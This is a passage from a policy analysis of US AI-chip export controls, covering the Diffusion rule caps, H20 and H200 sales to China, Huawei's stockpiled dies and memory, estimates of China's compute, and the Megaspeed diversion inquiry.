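The shares for cloud companies mattered more than the national allocation in any country where those companies wanted to build. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of its chips had qualified, its 7 percent share would have been about 350,000 H100e in a single country, or seven times that country's allocation.

The Diffusion rule set its limits as shares of the chips a company owned, so chips stored at home would have raised the number it could place abroad. Amazon expected to receive racks totaling between 228,000 and 304,000 H100e in August 2026. Storing them in American warehouses, without switching any on, would have let Amazon place another 16,000 to 21,000 H100e in one country outside the partner group. Selling chips to an investment vehicle and renting them back would have lowered the number a company could place abroad.

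The reporting requirements were better designed than the limits. Every February and August, approved cloud companies had to report to BIS, for each facility, the chips they had bought, transferred, installed and lost. Their totals had to include chips "transferred but not yet installed". Every January and July, they also had to report their inventory and when it had arrived. BIS could have used these reports to calculate the deployment lag for many of the largest buyers, which nobody outside the companies can now do with any confidence.

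Read literally, the itemized list of installed chips covered only data centers in the United States and the partner countries, which left out the places where the 7 percent limit applied. This gap was probably a drafting mistake, and the company-wide totals would have partly made up for it.

### Chips that arrive early

Suppose BIS had licensed 50,000 H100s for one country in June 2025. The chips arrive in September, but the data center has no power until September 2026. In June 2027 the operator scraps 10,000 of them. The room left under a limit of 50,000 depends on what the limit counts:

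| Date | Event | Room left if licenses count | Room left if installed chips count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | BIS licenses 50,000 chips | 0 | 50,000 |
| September 2025 | The chips reach a warehouse | 0 | 50,000 |
| September 2026 | The operator installs them | 0 | 0 |
| June 2027 | The operator scraps 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The country reaches a flow threshold based on licenses 15 months before the chips can run. If the threshold instead counted the stock of installed chips, the country could import another 50,000 before the first batch had power. It would exceed the limit only when an operator connected the 50,001st chip, and by then 100,000 chips would be in the country.

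BIS can refuse to license an export, but it has no practical way to stop a foreign company from plugging in a rack it already owns. A limit on installed chips would take effect when BIS had the least control. Counting chips when they are licensed also gives much more warning. The license for 50,000 H100s would come 16 months before they could finish a run of 10^26 operations, which would take about 29 days once they had power, at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed.

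The drawback of limiting exported volume is that a country with 50,000 chips in a warehouse is treated the same as one that has been running 50,000 for a year, and neither gets credit for chips it scraps. A stock threshold based on all chips held, running or not, would give credit for scrapped chips and still stop stockpiling, but it would need reliable reports from abroad on what had happened to each chip.

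A simple limit on shipments per period would also let the total keep growing. A limit of 50,000 chips every three years, for example, allows 100,000 after six years and 150,000 after nine. BIS instead kept a running total from 2025 and planned to review the allocations each year after 2027, so it was using cumulative shipments to approximate the installed stock.

### The case for the caps and against them

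The Biden administration wanted to keep the most important data centers in the United States and allied countries while still allowing widespread chip sales. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the country must not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". It also says the AI Diffusion rule simplifies both large and small chip orders. Anthropic supported the rule, partly because limits on third countries would make it harder for chips to reach China through them.

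Nvidia and Oracle objected that buyers who reached a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration added that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the administration announced it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

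The diplomatic objection was strong, because it is hard to see what security purpose required a cap on Switzerland. The argument about Chinese suppliers was weaker in 2025, because Huawei and the other Chinese designers could not make enough chips even for domestic buyers.

The caps were also far below what some governments wanted. In the week the administration dropped the rule, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Each year's imports would have been about 25 times the country's standard three-year allocation.

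### The H20: unlimited, then blocked, then unwanted

Sales to China followed separate rules, which until April 2025 limited the performance of each chip but not how many Nvidia could sell. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits that BIS had tightened in 2023. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, roughly 15 percent of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it quite good at inference.

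On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. At Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, the blocked shipments would have been 167,000 to 250,000 chips, but only about 25,000 to 38,000 H100e.

Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and on supplies it had committed to buy. This figure is a poor measure of the number of chips because it includes both finished products and parts for chips not yet built. In July 2025, Reuters put the inventory at 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, equal to roughly 100,000 H100e.

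Nvidia still had the H20s it had written down, and it soon sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. In July the US government promised to license sales to China after all, and in August it began issuing the licenses, having asked for 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, perhaps 4,000 chips, even though the US was now granting licenses.

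### Half of what Americans have bought

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's 8-bit speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions, but Nvidia's main Blackwell chips do not.

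The volume limit caps the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of the product's total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the product's launch to the date of the license application. H200s that an American company has scrapped or keeps in a warehouse still raise the limit.

BIS wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Counting shipments is a rough way to do that. Most of the American lead comes from Blackwell chips, which still face a presumption of denial, so the ratio is not the lead's main protection. The ratio is more effective against chips made specially for China, because a product with no American buyers would have an export ceiling of zero.

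Public figures allow a partial check of the limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) summarizes license records for Nvidia and AMD that Representative Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026. The records show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, Nvidia must have shipped about 1.76 million H200s to American customers to stay within the limit. That is possible, since it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, though many of those were H100s. Approving all 3.4 million would have raised the required figure to 6.8 million. AMD's chips have their own ceilings, so the comparison is inexact, but BIS could hardly have granted every request without breaking its own rule.

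The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, and will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. These requirements are easy to meet with H200s already in stock but much harder with new production, because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell dies with closely related processes. The condition does not mention high-bandwidth memory, most of which already goes into AI chips.

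An independent laboratory in the United States must also check every shipment, usually by testing a sample. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States and leave again. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that reexports and exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, and that Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on such chips at the same time. The government therefore earns money when the chips enter. Each shipment also leaves two customs records, which are better evidence than BIS has for most chips sold abroad.

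### Exported to China, but not imported

American approvals far exceeded deliveries. By May 2026 the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement included exports to Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

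Less than four months later, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though it had let several large internet companies bring in about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes.

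The last column below compares each number with China's existing compute, taken as 3.1 million H100e, or 10 percent of the roughly 31 million sold worldwide by mid-2026. It counts every chip as an H200, equal to 1 H100e.

| Stage | Chips | Addition to China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS | 3.4 million | 110% |
| Approved by BIS | More than 879,000 | 28% |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 19% |
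| Total Beijing might permit, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 6.5% |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | 80,000–109,000 | 3–4% |
| Received on the mainland, if "several" companies means five | 50,000 | Under 2% |
| Installed | Unknown | Unknown |

The sales estimate is based on revenue. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in that quarter. At 2025 prices of $22,000 to $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips.

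That is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold them all, it would have received $4,000 for each, barely more than they cost to make. Earlier sales can't explain the gap, given Kessler's testimony in July. Nvidia may still own most of the chips, which would add only about $2.1 billion to its inventory at production cost. Or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous people, may be much too high.

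US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse therefore already count toward the 50 percent limit, even though they have not entered the mainland, where Beijing controls imports separately.

Together, US and Chinese rules leave almost nowhere to install the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US allowance is up to 100,000 chips and that most of it must stay outside the mainland. But BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, so only Hong Kong and Macau remain. Running 600,000 H200s would take about 870 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than the Abilene campus had in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments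 reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes Hong Kong as unable to power the chips that must stay there.

If Beijing changed its position, BIS would probably have nothing more to decide about deliveries to the buyers it had already approved. If installed together, 600,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress gave no reason and did not rule out starting again.

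Two days later, a new BIS rule took effect that requires data centers to get a license before using advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also restores license requirements that predate the Diffusion rule and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips abroad. Compliance therefore depends on who uses the compute as well as where the chips are. BIS will find the user harder to check than the location, because customs records and export licenses don't show who is renting a data center's chips from month to month.

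### More compute or more dependence

The case against large sales is mostly about quantity. If China had received and installed everything the companies asked for, its AI compute would have roughly doubled. The approved chips alone would have increased it by more than a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted in the committee's report are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies.

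Kessler replies that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Developers who train on Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Each sale also denies revenue to a Chinese competitor.

Mainland prices are good evidence that Chinese companies would buy H200s if they could. By late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times its price a year earlier. But the Chinese government also understands the argument about dependence and has restricted imports for that reason. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. That policy would give China some of the compute that is hardest for it to replace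 while keeping much of its domestic market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

The U.S. government's own reversals have also weakened Kessler's case. A Chinese company that planned around the H20 in early 2025 lost its supply in April, was allowed to buy again in the summer, and then came under pressure from the Chinese government not to. After that, the company could reasonably design for Chinese chips even if that meant somewhat lower performance.

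Demand has meanwhile moved to weaker products that fall below the export rules' performance limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. If each card were only as fast as the H20, which has 15 percent of an H100's speed, 3 million would equal 450,000 H100e, three-quarters of the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. None of these cards would count toward the 50 percent limit on the H200.

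## Components bought before the ban: Huawei's stockpile

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI compute in its Ascend line of chips. In 2024 and 2025, it built many of these chips from foreign parts that US export controls were meant to keep from it. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* reports that TechInsights opened an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The two Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, so the memory probably came through other buyers.

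### Where the parts came from

The dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese company that ordered them from TSMC as if for its own products. Reverse engineering showed that they matched the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, as Blablová and Rahman recount in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. In mid-2025 it still faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion, about twice the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI estimates the purchase was worth.

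Estimates of the number of dies range from "more than 2 million", in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, to more than 2.9 million, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* had described the stock as thousands of wafers, a low volume compared with what SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, was making for Huawei. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had concluded that Huawei relied on the TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025.

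Chinese companies bought the memory more openly. Bloomberg learned in August 2024 that the US planned to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. BIS announced the control on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI also uses 13 million, so its figure is probably not an independent check.

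### What the parts could make

A 910C contains two dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of the 16-gigabyte kind in the stockpile. Some packages fail when the manufacturer joins the parts. The number of finished chips is therefore:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies / 2) and (stacks / 8)

Epoch AI assumes that the packaging yield is 80 percent and that Huawei received 80 percent of the memory. The table shows how many 910Cs each stock could support by itself.

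| Stock | Parts | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs at 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, low estimate | 2.0 million | 1.00 million | 0.80 million |
| TSMC dies, high estimate | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| HBM, if Huawei got all of it | 13.0 million | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| HBM, if Huawei got 80 percent | 10.4 million | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |

Patel and colleagues' figure, enough memory for 1.6 million 910Cs, assumes no packaging losses and no other buyers. Accounting for both lowers it to about 1 million.

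Whether dies or memory were scarcer depends on the estimates. With only 2 million TSMC dies, Huawei would have run out of dies first. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. No Chinese company could yet replace the foreign memory in volume, so memory limited how many Ascend chips Huawei could make.

The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits and counts it as about 0.76 H100e. Huawei's stockpile therefore held enough memory for chips totaling about 790,000 H100e.

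### How long the stock lasted

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used its stockpile to make roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. A 910B needs half as much memory as a 910C. After packaging losses, this production would have used about 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million HBM stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI also thinks that Huawei used HBM smuggled in during 2025 in place of stockpiled memory for about 150,000 chips, which raises the number it could make from the stockpile in 2026 to 430,000.

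Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would make 653,000 910Cs in 2025. At that rate, the stock left at the start of 2026 would have lasted a little over five months, or about eight with the smuggled memory. The stockpile would therefore have kept the 910C in production for 17 to 20 months after imports were supposed to stop at the end of 2024.

This result depends on the accuracy of the estimate of Huawei's output. Epoch AI puts 2025 output at 800,000 chips, Patel and colleagues at 805,000, and the research firm IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, at about 812,000. These estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI relies on other analysts' figures for Huawei. The lowest figure in circulation is 200,000. If that were correct and all the chips were 910Cs, Huawei would have entered 2026 with enough memory for about 840,000 more,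 three times Epoch AI's estimate of the leftover memory.

Prices suggest that memory did become scarce in 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the indicated price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. This evidence is indirect because the 950DT needs newer memory than most of the stockpile contained.

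### From parts to a running site

Some of these parts probably ended up in a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has had about 81,000 H100e running on 170 megawatts of IT power since August 2026. If all the chips were 910Cs, there would be about 107,000 of them, and making them would have taken 8 percent of the 13 million memory stacks.

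| Date | Milestone | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Building 2 running (projected) | 104,000 | 216 MW |

In February 2025, Building 1 was structurally complete and Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers. Building 1 was running less than four months later, but Building 4 took almost fifteen months. Epoch AI allows three months for installing the servers in Building 2, which would have been about right for Building 1 and nearly a year too short for Building 4.

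The production estimates can't be confirmed from the Horinger site. Huawei had made about 700,000 H100e of Ascend chips by the end of 2025, and the site's 81,000 would be less than an eighth of that. Huawei sells chips to many other companies, whose sites are mostly unmapped, and some chips may still be in storage. No one has counted the chips at Horinger either. Epoch AI infers their number partly from the site's cooling equipment and assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is occupied, a rate reported for the whole district.

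The site has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 690 for H100s and 1,210 for GB200s. Most of the gap with the GB200 comes from the chips. By the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, a 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion for a B200. Huawei also needs about three 910Cs to match one GB200, and each needs its share of servers and network equipment. Empty racks could also account for some of the gap, if the power estimate is for full racks.

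The same 170 megawatts could power GB200s with a computing capacity of about 206,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's total compute range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e for roughly the same date, mostly because they cover different chips. The highest comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology. It adds up four sources:

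| Source of compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of it is outside China, and that part is the least certain because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

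Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, excluding rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds an estimated 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips, which would bring the total to about 2 million, roughly a third of it smuggled. That is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China, but ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, so the two totals are not fully independent.

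A second ChinaTalk article also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, starting from demand. It estimates that answering users' requests takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so this requires an installed base of 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of 558,000. The article then divides 558,000 by 0.2 because it assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed or idle.

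I think this last step counts idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Averaged over the year, the article's training budget equals only about 34,000 H100e running continuously. Dividing the 271,000 that are running by 0.2 gives a total of about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The 20 percent is a guess based on conversations, so we can't use this method to determine how many Chinese chips are in warehouses.

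Official Chinese compute totals can also be misread if the precision of the operations is mistaken. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations per second), measured in 32-bit operations. An H100 performs about 67 trillion of these per second outside its specialized AI circuits, so the target would take about 4.5 million H100s. Misreading the target as 8-bit operations would give about 150,000.

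A reader's comment on the first ChinaTalk article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. The comment doesn't specify the numerical precision. The total would equal about 800,000 H100e at 8-bit precision or 1.6 million at 16-bit, and the larger figure fits the outside estimates better.

The Substrate's *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* forecasts how much compute China will add during the year, so its figure can't be compared directly with these totals. The forecast was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 800,000 H100e, with 60 percent coming from legally imported H200s and about a quarter from Huawei. Beijing then kept out most of the H200s. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make about 880,000 H100e in 2026, more than four times what the forecast implied. China may therefore add about as much compute as The Substrate expected,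 but mostly from Huawei.

None of these totals includes unassembled parts. By Epoch AI's figures, the memory left at the end of 2025 was enough for another 210,000 H100e, about a tenth of Epoch AI's total for China.

### What a count of finished chips misses

The omission was larger a year earlier. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, or roughly 200,000 H100e. Its memory stock was enough for about four times that much compute. A stock threshold that covered only finished chips would have missed most of the compute Huawei was about to have.

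Counting parts is harder than counting chips, because dies without memory can't train anything. A regulator would have to estimate how many complete chips the parts could make, as in the formula above. For Huawei, HBM is probably the best part to count, since it was the part in short supply.

The memory control did start upstream of the finished chip, but its weakness was that it gave a month's notice. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the 7 million stacks that Samsung delivered in that last month would make about 560,000 910Cs, or around 430,000 H100e, more than five times the compute at Horinger. Some notice is hard to avoid, since companies need time to learn what a new rule requires. But BIS could have capped sales during that month at their earlier level, which would have left time to comply without allowing a rush. The cap would not have affected purchases made between the leak in August and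 the announcement in December.

Chinese companies have stockpiled chipmaking equipment in the same way. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match US equipment controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of machines. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. As of September 2025, the US had not done so.

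### Stockpiles run down

The best argument against worrying too much about stockpiles is that they are finite and go out of date. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the old memory in 2026. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that doesn't suit the 950DT, so Huawei can use it only in designs like the 910C. The whole stock, at 790,000 H100e, amounted to less than one month of Nvidia's shipments in late 2025.

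Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in H100e. That doesn't support Nvidia's warning, reported by The Wire China, that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, because it was asking the US government to let it sell more chips to China.

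But output didn't fall as the stock ran down. Patel and colleagues had predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. About half are the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work with slower, more available memory. The stockpile gave Huawei time to make that change. The new chips are weaker, at about half an H100e each, partly because Huawei shrank the dies. It probably did this so that SMIC could make them with fewer defects.

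Stockpiled tools are a more lasting problem than stockpiled memory because the tools can keep producing for years. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer generation of memory, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it was preparing to start production even though only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Epoch AI still expects that if Huawei has only Chinese memory, its compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

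Huawei may not depend on Chinese memory alone. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, yet Huawei was shipping it without naming a source. The memory could have come from a Chinese supplier's early output, a stockpile larger than anyone estimated, or smuggling.

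## Chips that left the declared route: Megaspeed and the server prosecutions

A chip is diverted when it goes to a place or user that its export permission did not cover. By then it has already appeared in the seller's revenue, and usually in the intended country's customs records, so anyone using either source will still count it in that country. US officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, on suspicion that some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no prosecutor had announced charges against it by 1 December 2026.

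### What Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its Singapore business. At the end of that year it had $5.7 million in cash, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by Bloomberg. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 AI chips. More than half were Blackwells, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Megaspeed has not explained where the money came from.

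The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) had earlier found only about $2 billion, in more than 200 shipments between June 2024 and June 2025. It covered one Malaysian subsidiary over a shorter period, so both totals can be right.

According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion rule that day. If each non-Blackwell chip counts as one H100e, Megaspeed's imports through November come to at least 240,000 H100e, nearly five times the rule's standard three-year allocation for a country.

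Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centers several times in 2025. According to Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, the staff cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported through November 2025 | 136,000 |
| Cataloged by Nvidia | 86,000 |
| Difference | 50,000 |
| GB300s that arrived in November 2025 | 17,544 |
| Difference if Nvidia cataloged the sites before those arrived | About 32,000 |

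The November shipment appears in Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg published a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, values it at $787 million, or about $44,900 per chip, which is a normal price for a GB300. So up to a third of the gap may be chips that had only just arrived.

The Blackwells are harder to explain. Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000 of them, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand in the data centers. Fewer than 68,000 of the imported chips were of other kinds. Even if Nvidia saw all of those, its total of 86,000 must have included at least 10,000 more chips. These may have been Blackwells in storage, or chips missing from the customs data. If they were missing from the customs data, more than 50,000 of the imported chips were unaccounted for.

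Nvidia has consistently said it found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips its partners had shipped "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and had checked warehouses, but it would not say how many chips the warehouses held.

Bloomberg later found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The gap between the customs records and the catalog is the same size. If Nvidia checked the sites against a list that was missing 50,000 chips, it could have found everything on the list and still missed them. This is a guess, but it would reconcile Nvidia's statements with the trade records without assuming a miscount at the sites. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied having any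 of Megaspeed's equipment, which an incomplete list would not explain. The company would not discuss the discrepancy.

Power capacity gives another rough check on how many chips were running. Megaspeed's largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, which had set aside 68.4 megawatts for it. Running all 136,000 chips would take about 240 megawatts of IT power, so the other sites combined would have needed two and a half times the capacity of the largest one. It seems likely that tens of thousands of the chips weren't running in Malaysia or Indonesia in November 2025. But a company that bought chips too early and had to store them, as Microsoft and Amazon did, would also have chips that weren't running.

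### The inquiry

The short official account comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Most of the other details come from unnamed officials, so the table lists the basis for each event.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits a Malaysian site, where Nvidia hardware is still in boxes | Unnamed people familiar with the visit |
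| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers check a site and interview the chief executive | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails BIS staff about the case, and they decline a meeting | Unnamed Commerce official |
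| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Press report |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed hires an American law firm to count its chips | Megaspeed |

How the Megaspeed case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is disputed. The order of events doesn't establish that Nvidia's intervention ended the Commerce inquiry, although the title of *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests it did. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Nvidia's lawyer told BIS staff that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the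 bureau, had approved the contact. Hours after the staff forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The Commerce Department says it did so. Handing a case to prosecutors is also normal when it may lead to criminal charges.

The move did harm if it slowed the search for the chips. Singapore, which was running its own investigation, says it received "limited information or assistance" from the American side. The joint statement includes no count from the June 2025 check and no information on whether officials have located the chips since.

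Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that Commerce allowed. This ban is also hard to reconcile with the GB300s that arrived in November 2025. But most of Megaspeed's earlier chips had come through Aivres, a server company in California, rather than directly from Nvidia, and a ban by the chip designer has little effect unless the companies that build its chips into servers apply it too.

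Megaspeed says it follows American export law and cooperated with the inspections. Its law firm is to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that listed each chip's serial number and location, and that an outsider could compare with the import records, would be much more useful evidence than a new total.

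Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed could have been illegal even if every chip is in its declared place, because Nvidia would have needed a license if Megaspeed were a Chinese company in practice. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

### The $2.5 billion of servers

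In the other large case, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 charging three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

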